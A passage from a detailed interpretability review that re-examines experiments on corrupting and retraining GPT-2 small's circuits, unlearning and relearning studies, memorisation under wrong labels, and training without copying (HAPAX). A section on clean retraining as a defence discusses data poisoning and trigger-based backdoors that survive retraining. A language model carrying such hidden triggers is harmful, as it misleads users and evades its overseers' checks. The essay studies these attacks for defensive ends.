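When Hanna and colleagues supplied the real start year only through the circuit and "01" everywhere else, the score was 72.7%. When they swapped the two, it was −36.6%. Their account of how the year reaches the MLPs is less complete. When they erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the score fell only to 64.7%.

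### The clean control

After 3 epochs of training on correct sentences, the model scored 95%. Its circuit alone scored 84%, slightly more than the full original GPT-2 small. Chhabra and colleagues found that the components kept their roles but produced larger outputs. L9H1, one of the seven heads, still attended to the start year, and its average output along that year's unembedding vector rose from 17.31 to 36.72. In MLP 9, the largest gaps between later and earlier years grew from about 40 to 140.

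These figures don't show that L9H1 became twice as influential. The logit lens leaves out the final normalisation step, which would keep the model's logits about the same if every component's output doubled. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their neuron measurements with path patching, which includes this step, they got the same patterns at different magnitudes. The logit lens is therefore better evidence of an output's shape than of its strength.

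### Training on earlier years

After 3 epochs on the corrupted data, the score was −97%. If the model gives all its probability to two-digit years, this means 98.5% of it falls on years up to the start year and 1.5% on later ones.

The model almost certainly still uses the start year. Suppose start years are evenly spread and each training answer is drawn evenly from the years below the start year. A model that ignored the start year could at best learn how common each answer is overall. Early years would be the most common, so on average such a model would put 75% of its probability below the start year and score −50%. It could reach −97% only by putting almost all its probability on the first few years, which would raise its training loss.

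The logit lens results also suggest that the model is really comparing years. Chhabra and colleagues found that the triangle in MLP 9 had flipped, so the layer now promoted years before the start year. They report the same change in other MLPs.

The gradient may explain why the MLPs would change this way. Along the direct path to the logits, one training step changes each neuron's output vector in proportion to its activation. For a sentence starting in 1713, the output vectors of the neurons most active for "13" shift towards the earlier years and away from the later ones. Repeating this over many start years could flip the triangle while the heads keep supplying the same information. The start year is as useful for this data as for the original task, just as the repeated name stayed useful in the subject-duplication data.

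Changes in earlier layers could explain why the Negative Name Mover Heads flipped, but are less likely to explain the change in the MLPs. GPT-2 small predicts later years even when the prompt is "The war ended in the year 1713 and started in the year 17", and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. Giving the original MLPs a different start year therefore wouldn't make them favour earlier years. At least one MLP's weights have probably changed, but not necessarily MLP 9's, because MLP 9 reads the output of MLP 8.

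Part of the reversal may not involve comparing years. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to break GPT-2 small's MLPs into simpler components. One influential component in layer 8 promotes large two-digit numbers regardless of the start year. Weakening this kind of general preference would lower the loss on most of the corrupted sentences. But Goodfire chose the components using a single prompt with the start year 1711, so we don't know how much this preference contributes across the task.

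### Which heads left the circuit

In Chhabra and colleagues' diagrams, the circuit has 15 attention heads after clean training. After corrupted training, 8 of those heads remain and 3 new ones appear. This contradicts their written claims that most of the heads dropped out and that no new ones joined.

| Heads | Published circuit | After clean training | After corrupted training |
|---|---|---|---|
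| L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L8H8, L8H11, L9H1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L7H2, L8H1, L10H7 | No | No | Yes |

L8H1 is their example of a head that kept its role, because it attends strongly to the start year and promotes it. It may well have done this in the original model, but it wasn't in either of the earlier circuits. Its output is also weak, as the scale on its logit-lens plot goes up to about 15, compared with 80 for L9H1 after clean training.

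L10H7 is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads from the name-completion task. It might suppress the start year when earlier layers predict it, since the start year is never the answer, but nobody has tested this.

L8H11 also appears in both tasks. Chhabra and colleagues described it as a newly formed Name Mover Head after subject-duplication training. But in the original GPT-2 small, it already attends to the start year and promotes that token at the end of the prompt, so the training may have extended an existing copying ability to names.

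### Damaged heads and unneeded heads

For this task, Chhabra and colleagues used an automatic method to find circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or connections between components, and patching them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimated change in the loss is

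(*z′_u* − *z_u*) · ∇_v *L*

where *z_u* and *z′_u* are the outputs of *u* on the normal and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v *L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. In the original version, described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), researchers rank the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keep the top *k*.

The estimate can miss an important edge if the gradient is close to zero on the normal prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Chhabra and colleagues used this version, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

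Under this formula, a head can drop out of the circuit without being damaged. If L9H1 stopped carrying the start year, *z′_u* − *z_u* would shrink. If L9H1 worked as before but later layers stopped responding to it, the gradient would shrink instead. L9H1 could also drop out with an unchanged score if other edges overtook it in the ranking. The attention pattern and logit lens of L9H1 in the corrupted model would help distinguish these cases, but Chhabra and colleagues show them only for L8H1. L9H1 returned to the circuit when they retrained the model on clean data, which is compatible with any of these explanations.

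The choice of corrupted prompts could also hide a working head. In a simplified example, the start year ends in 41 and the model spreads its probability evenly over the years it treats as valid.

| Model | Score with "41" | Score after swapping in "01" | Score after swapping in "99" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with later years | 100% | 18% | No valid later year |
| Answers with earlier years | −100% | About −100% | 15% |

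Replacing "41" with "01" makes the original model spread its predictions over nearly all years, so its score falls. Given "01", the reversed model would predict the earliest years, which are still below 41. Its score would barely change even if it relied entirely on the heads that carry the start year, and EAP-IG would tend to rank those heads as unimportant. Using "99" instead would avoid this problem. Chhabra and colleagues don't say which corrupted prompts they used for the reversed model. If they kept the standard "01" prompts and score, the absence of L9H1 is weak evidence that the model no longer uses it.

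EAP-IG can also give unstable results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of sentences from the same distribution. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing several settings at once produces very different circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. To show that corrupted training removed L9H1, researchers would have to repeat the search on several samples and find the head regularly in the clean model but rarely in the corrupted one.

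### Comparing the two tasks

The lists of heads from the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because Chhabra and colleagues found the name-completion circuits by hand with path patching and the year-comparison circuits with EAP-IG. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested how much the choice of method matters in the original GPT-2 small. On name completion, circuits from EAP-IG recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from ordinary activation patching quickly passed 80%. On year comparison, activation patching had no clear advantage. EAP-IG was therefore a reasonable choice for year comparison, but it would probably have found a different circuit for name completion.

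The contrast between heads and MLPs doesn't depend on the discovery method. Hanna and colleagues had already found by path patching that the MLPs make the comparison, and the logit lens shows the flip in MLP 9 without any circuit search. Heads can copy the answer to a name-completion prompt from the sentence, but the answer to a year-comparison prompt usually isn't there, so the model has to compute it from the start year. In both tasks, reversing the answer changed the components that select it. Some components that supply the relevant information dropped out of the year-comparison circuit or lost influence in name completion, but it isn't clear that any were damaged.

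### Whether the change was localised

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the corruption was localised to the circuit. This is a weak claim here because the circuit they found after clean training includes all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the model's weights outside the embeddings. A change in any MLP would therefore count as a change within the circuit. The published circuit is a stricter standard, but even its fuller version contains eight of the MLPs.

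The circuits after clean and corrupted training share 19 of the 30 heads and MLPs that appear in either, an overlap of 0.63. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that overlaps of about this size are a poor guide to whether two circuits work the same way. In one pair of tasks with an overlap of 0.58, the first task's circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the second task, but the second task's circuit recovered only 20% on the first. They recommend running each circuit on the other's task. The equivalent here would be to run the clean circuit inside the corrupted model. Chhabra and colleagues don't report this, or even how well the corrupted model's own circuit performs alone.

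The changes are only partly in the same places as those from other fine-tuning. On the mathematical tasks that Wang, Hu and colleagues studied, training added components mainly in the middle and later layers and changed little in the early ones. The corrupted model's three new heads fit this pattern, since they are in layers 7, 8 and 10, but three of the seven heads that dropped out are in the first two layers.

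Swapping weights would test localisation more directly. Researchers could copy MLPs 8 to 11 from the corrupted model into the original GPT-2 small. If the model then gave earlier years, changes in those four layers would be enough to reverse the task. Copying the original four MLPs into the corrupted model would test whether the heads still provide the start year in a form those layers can use. If the score returned to about 80%, L9H1 and the other missing heads would either still work or not be needed for the original comparison.

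## Retraining corrupted models on clean data

Chhabra and colleagues took the two corrupted name-completion models that had changed and the corrupted year-comparison model, and trained each on clean data for as many epochs as they had trained it on corrupted data. All three gave the right answers again, and Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the models relearned their original mechanisms. The result doesn't show whether those mechanisms survived the corruption or the clean data rebuilt them.

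### What came back

The name-moving model was trained for 3 epochs on corrupted data and then 3 on clean data, and the subject-duplication model for 5 epochs on each. After retraining on clean data, the Name Mover Head L9H9 copied the indirect object again, more strongly than in the original GPT-2 small. Chhabra and colleagues report similar recoveries in the other heads.

The circuits they then found in the retrained models reached 95% of the full model's logit difference after name moving and 96% after subject duplication, compared with 87% for the published circuit in GPT-2 small. Each percentage compares a circuit with the model it came from, so it doesn't measure how much of the original mechanism returned. A model that learned to do the task with entirely different heads could also contain a circuit that reaches 95%.

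The circuits' components are better evidence, and Chhabra and colleagues describe them as similar to the original ones. They mark some components of both circuits as new in their diagrams, but don't name them or explain what they do in the text. Clean training adds heads to GPT-2 small's circuit even without earlier corruption, so the new components may have nothing to do with the corruption. Chhabra and colleagues also don't give the retrained models' average logit differences, so we can't tell whether the name-moving model caught up with GPT-2 small, which reached 11.56 after 3 epochs of clean training alone.

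The results for the year task are easier to compare. Retraining raised the model's score from −97% to 94% in 3 epochs, almost the same as the 95% that GPT-2 small reached after 3 epochs on clean data. Chhabra and colleagues report 88% for the new circuit, but they don't make clear whether this is the circuit's own score or its share of the full model's score. If it is a share, the circuit's own score would be about 83%. The head L9H1, which was missing from the corrupted model's circuit, returned to the circuit, where it attended to the start year and promoted it. MLP 9 went back to promoting later years instead of earlier ones.

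### The term "neuroplasticity"

Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity. They took the term from *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), which used it for a model's ability to regain a concept after losing the neurons that represented it. Lo and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

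In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the pruning cut the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915. The last layer had the highest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names before pruning, but a middle layer had the highest share after retraining. Many of the neurons that took over had previously responded to related words. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond also to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, but they caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is unclear.

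They also pruned random neurons in DistilGPT2 as a control. This lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The randomly pruned model took longer to recover, but it had also lost much more performance, so the control doesn't show that concepts have a special ability to return.

Lo and colleagues removed neurons, so the concept had to return somewhere else. Chhabra and colleagues left every component in place, and the mechanism returned largely to the heads that had carried it out before. They extended the term to cover both cases, but the two recoveries may have quite different explanations. A concept that reappears in new neurons has been at least partly rebuilt, whereas a head that resumes its old role may have kept some of the weights it needs.

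### Why recovery alone doesn't settle the question

Retraining on clean data should restore the right answers even if the corruption destroyed the mechanism, because every clean sentence teaches the task. The first clean update also pushes the logit difference up harder than in GPT-2 small, where the push is 0.52. The push is about 1 in the name-moving model, if that model gives every name a probability of 1%, and almost 2 in the subject-duplication model. These figures don't depend on whether the heads still contain anything useful.

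The return of L9H9 to its old role is better evidence that something survived. In separate training runs, different heads often end up with the same role, as the suppressing heads did in the two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained. If the corruption had erased every trace of the original circuit, there would be no particular reason for L9H9 to resume copying. But the surviving trace could lie outside L9H9. In the name-moving model, the Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads had never stopped working, so retraining only had to repair the later steps. Those surviving heads may have made L9H9 the easiest head to repair.

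### The missing comparison

A fair test would train two models on the same clean sentences and count the updates each needed to regain a logit difference of 3.56. One would be the corrupted model, and the other would be a copy of GPT-2 small with the weights of the circuit's heads reset to random values. If the corrupted model needed far fewer updates, its heads must have kept something useful. If both needed about the same number, the clean data could build the mechanism equally well from either starting point.

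Random heads would also disrupt the model's other predictions, which could slow relearning for reasons unrelated to names. Resetting the same number of heads outside the circuit would show how large this effect is. The models would also start from different scores, and the subject-duplication model would have to lose a strong preference for the wrong name before it could prefer the right one.

Unlearning can make a model relearn an ability more slowly than a model that never had it. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one class of images with a control generator retrained from scratch. After 50 relearning updates, the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on faces. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is gone, because the unlearning may have added something that suppresses it.

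In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on other tasks. They trained small language models to write stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Their control was a model whose original training data had no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of their fine-tuning methods, which lowered that share to the same starting point as the control's.

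| Updates of retraining | Model that had unlearned twists | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model had a clear head start, but by the end the control had caught up. Measured only after 3,000 updates, the two would have looked alike, and Chhabra and colleagues measured their models only at the end of retraining. (Nearly all of Jain and colleagues' percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that they judged few stories per model.)

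Jain and colleagues also found more direct evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability. They trained small transformers to count several letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only "b", using strings in which "b" always appeared once more than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting "a" and adding one. With a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored much of its ability to count "a" without any retraining. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an intact ability a wrapper. If the corruption in GPT-2 small were a wrapper, disabling a few components should restore the right answers.

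### How much can survive

Earlier learning may also survive retraining to varying degrees. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models of 109 million parameters on German, then on French. The models soon lost their German. When the researchers paired the retrained sound-processing part with the original German text-producing part, accuracy fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% that the text-producing part reached with shuffled sound.

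When the models later trained on German again, they needed 14.3% fewer updates to reach 70% accuracy than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English, so most of the saving came from having learned German before rather than from having learned just any other language first. The original German training therefore had a small lasting effect.

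To find the trace, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French models and the French-only models before retraining. The head start shrank most when they swapped the first four of the 12 layers that process sound. Researchers could do the same with attention heads by putting the reset Name Mover Heads into the corrupted GPT-2 small, retraining it, and measuring how much of its head start remained. Repeating this with the S-Inhibition Heads would show which class had kept more of the original mechanism.

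Another approach is to retrain a model on data that can't teach the lost ability. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to make it forget a set of facts. Retraining on 10% or 30% of those facts brought back many of the others. Retraining on 1,000 general instructions and answers from a public dataset did the same in most cases. Since a model can't learn a specific fact from unrelated examples, the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes recent unlearning methods for language models as vulnerable to relearning.

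An equivalent test in GPT-2 small would retrain a corrupted name-completion model on clean year-comparison sentences, which contain no names to copy. If the model began to favour "Mary" again, it couldn't have learned to do so from those sentences. A failure to recover would be less informative, because the mechanism might have survived but need more relevant data to become active again.

### Networks trained on partly wrong answers

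Arithmetic makes it easier to see whether a network can keep a rule despite training on wrong answers, because researchers know what the rule looks like inside the network. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. They trained small two-layer networks on half of all possible sums, after replacing the correct answers with random ones in 35% of the training examples.

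Neurons that implement the rule have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave. Each one turns the first number into cos *a* and the second into cos *b*, adds them and squares the result. The square contains the term 2 cos *a* cos *b*, which equals cos(*a* + *b*) + cos(*a* − *b*). The cos(*a* + *b*) term depends only on the sum of the two numbers and repeats when that sum wraps around. Combining many neurons with different waves cancels the unwanted terms and leaves a peak at the right answer.

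Doshi and colleagues measured how wave-like each neuron is with the inverse participation ratio

IPR = Σ_f |*w_f*|⁴ / (Σ_f |*w_f*|²)²

where *w_f* is the strength of frequency *f* in the neuron's weights. The ratio is close to 1 if one frequency dominates and falls to 1/*p*, where *p* is the modulus, if all frequencies are equally strong.

Without measures to discourage memorisation, the networks learned the wrong answers in the training data and still got nearly all new sums right. They stored the rule mostly in neurons with high ratios and the wrong answers mostly in a separate group with low ratios. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting from the lowest ratio, the network lost the memorised wrong answers but still got new sums right. Starting from the highest ratio removed the rule and left the wrong answers in place.

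This separation doesn't always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained similar networks on data in which as many as 80% of the answers were wrong. The networks did badly on new sums, as if they had never found the rule. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, which raised accuracy on new sums to nearly 100%. This filter relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves, but it doesn't set how the waves line up, which the networks had to learn to answer correctly. The networks had therefore learned the rule, but the other frequencies masked it.

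Removing whole neurons helped much less than filtering, even though Liu and Lu ranked them with the same ratio that Doshi and colleagues used. Individual neurons contributed to both the rule and the memorised answers. If GPT-2 small's heads also have mixed roles, a search for intact and corrupted heads could miss a surviving mechanism that shares its heads with the corruption.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a similar overlap in small transformers, the type of network used for language models. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. At first, the model gave the right first digit even for sums with wrong answers in the training data, but it later memorised those wrong answers. After that, the logit lens still showed the right first digit at the second-to-last layer for about half of these sums, and the final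 layer replaced it with the memorised one.

Much of the memorisation consisted of small adjustments to existing neurons. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564, and the neuron that mattered most for this error went from an activation of 2.07 on that sum before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. It responded to most other sums much as before. When Du and colleagues replaced the final model's MLP activations with those from before memorisation, most of the memorised errors disappeared and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. Researchers could do the same with GPT-2 small by patching the original model's activations into a corrupted one.

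Training still rewarded these networks for keeping the rule, because some of their training answers were right. Liu and Lu spread the errors over 112 other numbers, so even when 80% of the answers were wrong, the right answer was 28 times as common as any particular wrong one. The name-moving and subject-duplication data don't favour the right answer. The arithmetic studies show that a network can give wrong outputs while its rule remains intact, but they don't show whether a rule survives when no training example rewards it.

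### Clean retraining as a defence

Chhabra and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on clean data as a possible defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Their results support this when the model fails openly on a known task and the defender has thousands of correct examples of that task. If the poisoning happened during fine-tuning, as it did in their experiments, the defender may find it simpler to go back to the model's earlier weights.

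An attacker is more likely to poison a small part of the data and tie the bad behaviour to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so that the model works normally without it. Clean sentences would not contain the trigger, so training on them would do little to change the components that detect it. The duplication data probably left the repeat-detecting heads unchanged for the same reason. Chhabra and colleagues tested no triggers, and they retrained only on sentences made for the affected task, so their experiments don't show whether ordinary clean text would work.

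Good answers after retraining also don't prove that the corruption is gone. Clean training could have put a wrapper over the corrupted behaviour, just as fine-tuning put one over counting in Jain and colleagues' models. To check, researchers could train the recovered model on a small amount of subject-duplication data and do the same with a model that had seen only clean data. If the recovered model started answering "Mark" much sooner than the clean one, retraining had hidden the corruption without removing it, and later fine-tuning might bring it back.

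Preventing memorisation in the first place can work better when most of the data is right. Doshi and colleagues added weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and some of their networks then learned none of the wrong answers. These networks scored about 65% on the training data, where 35% of the answers were wrong, and 100% on new sums. But the wrong answers were random, so a network could fit them only by memorising each one separately. A trigger that always leads to the same bad behaviour is a simple rule, and weight decay would do little to stop a network from learning it.

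## Removing the training signal for copying during pretraining

Chhabra and colleagues retrained a model whose attention heads had already formed. Disabling a type of head in a finished model can't show whether the model needed it to learn something else, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. To test that, researchers have to interfere while the heads are still forming.

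In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have copied correctly. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The 2026 revision of the paper is titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

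### The hypothesis about induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, such as by picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might carry out most of it. In their models, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using context over the same period. When they altered the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads, that model also got better at using context.

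Olsson and colleagues also checked which predictions changed in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Induction heads would produce both effects. But the researchers cautioned that induction heads and in-context learning might share a cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of several layers.

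*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than disabling induction heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three further models. However, many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training, which HAPAX comes close to doing.

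### Which tokens count towards the loss

HAPAX masks a token, meaning that it leaves the token out of the loss, if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the context window. With *x_j* as the token at position *j*, the set of masked positions is

*M* = { *j* : (*x_{i−1}*, *x_i*) = (*x_{j−1}*, *x_j*) for some *i* < *j* }

The loss is the average of −log *p* over the unmasked positions. The model still reads the masked tokens as input, so the method changes what the model learns to predict without deleting or reweighting any text.

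Take the phrase "the old dog chased the old cat and the old dog slept", with each word as one token. No pair repeats in the first four words, so they all count. The rest work as follows:

| Token | What followed the preceding word earlier | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| the | Nothing yet | Yes |
| old | old | No |
| cat | dog | Yes |
| and | Nothing yet | Yes |
| the | Nothing yet | Yes |
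| old | old | No |
| dog | dog, cat | No |
| slept | chased | Yes |

The rule removes every token that copying would predict correctly but keeps "cat" and "slept", which copying would get wrong. HAPAX therefore penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 where the text has "cat". The gradient pushes the logit of "dog" down by 0.3. In normal training, cases where the earlier continuation is correct push the other way, but HAPAX removes those cases from the loss. The best strategy on the remaining tokens is to give no probability to anything that has already followed the current token. The model therefore still benefits from finding the earlier continuation, because it can then avoid predicting it.

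### The training runs and the random-masking control

The main models had 1 billion parameters and the same architecture and settings as Pythia. Şahin and colleagues trained them for 19,900 steps, about a seventh of Pythia's full training, on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. HAPAX masked 31.7% of those tokens.

A stricter variant masked 52.5%, because it also counted two tokens as the same if their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input, were similar enough. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a model could still learn to copy from one to the other under the basic rule. The similarity threshold was only 0.3, so the stricter variant also removed much training signal unrelated to copying.

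Masking nearly a third of the tokens could slow learning in general, whichever tokens they are. To test for this, Şahin and colleagues trained a control in which they masked tokens at random. They measured copying with a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by its first 24 tokens again, after which the model should give the 25th. At step 5,000, the results were:

| Training | Copying accuracy | Validation loss |
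|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random masking had almost no effect on copying, so the choice of tokens explains the collapse. This control doesn't separate the effects of the lost reward and the added penalty. Researchers could separate them by masking every token whose predecessor had appeared before, including "cat" and "slept" in the example.

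A language model may form fewer induction heads if another component does most of the copying, even when copying still helps it predict text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of such a model contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, although the whole system copied better than they did.

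HAPAX's validation loss is high partly because it includes repeated tokens that the model wasn't trained to predict. On tokens that copying can't predict, its loss was lower than the normal model's at both positions Şahin and colleagues checked. Part of that advantage may come from ruling out repeats. If a normal model gives 0.3 of its probability to tokens that would repeat an earlier sequence, moving that share proportionally to all other tokens lowers the loss by −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, without any better understanding of the text.

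By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at copying random sequences was 34% of the normal model's, up from a seventh at step 5,000, which suggests that some copying developed despite the masking. But its copying of repeated Wikipedia passages got worse as training went on. The stricter variant finished training with 11% of the normal model's accuracy on random sequences.

The loss of copying also hurt performance on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. Of the 24 such tasks that showed a significant difference, HAPAX did worse on 23. When the task was to choose the first of three listed words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three.

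### Attempts to suppress the heads directly

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to stop induction heads from forming by keeping the normal loss and adding a penalty for the heads' typical attention pattern. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but kept it on natural text. Computing the penalty on the training text itself weakened the pattern everywhere, but the model still copied by reading the information from a neighbouring position.

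They also reset the weights of any head that began to look like an induction head. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as normal training. When they also reset the optimiser's stored values for those heads, training stalled. As long as copying lowered the loss, the model learned other ways to copy. The disappearance of induction heads therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped copying, so there is reason to measure copying directly as well as count the heads.

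### The heads that remained

The usual test for induction heads is the prefix-matching score. A researcher repeats a sequence of *s* random tokens and measures how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence:

score = (1/(*s* − 1)) Σ_i *A_{s+i, i+1}*

Here *i* runs from 1 to *s* − 1, and *A* is the head's attention pattern. In normal training, 12 of the model's 128 heads exceeded 80% at some point, and many of them peaked suddenly and then declined. Under HAPAX, only one head, L8H5, exceeded 80%, and the scores rose gradually. Two more pairs of runs, with different random seeds, on different hardware and for 18,000 steps, gave similar counts, with 8 and 9 heads exceeding 80% in normal training and 1 and 2 under HAPAX.

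The score measures only where a head attends, but Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. To test whether high-scoring heads do this, Şahin and colleagues mean-ablated the top ten one at a time at the final position. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten had been lowering the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the normal model. McDougall and colleagues call such heads anti-induction heads.

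The penalty on copying could explain the six suppressing heads. Under HAPAX, a head that finds the earlier continuation and lowers its logit reduces the loss on words like "cat". These heads may therefore be a product of HAPAX training rather than weak remnants of induction heads.

Şahin and colleagues propose another reason prefix matching survives. The previous-token heads that induction heads depend on might form for other purposes, such as assembling words from several tokens. Later heads might then attend to the information those heads write, without being trained to do so.

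They tested this with a copy of the normal model whose weights were still random. They replaced the output of its layer 4 with the output of the same layer from step 5,000, when that layer contained a previous-token head but no strong induction head. The highest prefix-matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after patching were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model. Two of the HAPAX model's top three, including L8H5, also scored higher after the patch. (Both models started from the same random weights.)

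Random initialization therefore seems to favour certain heads. But evenly spread attention would already score about 0.03, and 0.122 is far below the nearly 100% that L8H5 eventually reached. Most of that increase must have come from training, even under HAPAX.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. HAPAX averaged 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. The difference was significant on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them and worse on nine.

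Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score well by copying it. Şahin and colleagues therefore reran the tasks without examples that shared the answer. The normal model's average fell to 15.1%, while HAPAX's rose to 22.1%. The table includes six of the nine tasks on which performance got worse in the first test and two on which it improved.

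| Task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a passage | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Topic of a news item | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Common-sense questions | 20.4% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| Musician's instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Person's occupation | 18.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Capitalising a whole word | 78.2% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 59.0% |
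| Country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Plural of a noun | 63.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The normal model's scores on sentiment and instruments fell almost to zero in the second test, which excluded the answer from the prompt, so most of its advantage on those tasks came from copying the answer. Excluding the answer changed neither model's score on capitalising a whole word, so HAPAX was worse at that task itself.

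The second test has the opposite bias. It favours HAPAX, which trains a model not to repeat, because repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. If passages are either positive or negative and the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative". A model could then succeed by avoiding the word it has just seen five times. The scores suggest this happened. A model that recognises sentiment shouldn't do worse when some examples show the correct label, yet the HAPAX model scored 17.4% with such examples and 36.8% without them.

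The capital and plural tasks give better evidence because their examples seldom contain the answer. HAPAX did better on both, though perhaps partly because it was less likely to repeat "Athens" or "Beijing" from the examples when asked for Egypt's capital. Comparing the probability of "Cairo" with those of other capitals absent from the prompt would remove this advantage.

The pattern was similar in models with 2.8 billion parameters, which Şahin and colleagues trained on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX averaged 25.2% against 23.0% in the first test and 30.3% against 18.4% in the second. It was now better at capitalising words, but still much worse at naming instruments when the examples could share the answer. Its sentiment score rose from 28.8% to 86.7% when the examples excluded the answer, which is an even clearer sign of avoidance.

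The stricter variant did worse, at 10.9% in the first test and 12.8% in the second. But it beat the normal model on translating single words into English, 7.9% to 4.3%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the similarity rule masks many words of the same language but few translations, so translation kept more of its training signal. The variant's poor average could come from weaker copying or from the loss of other useful signal.

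### The flaw in the token-loss measure

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in a different way, by how much easier prediction becomes as the text goes on. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀

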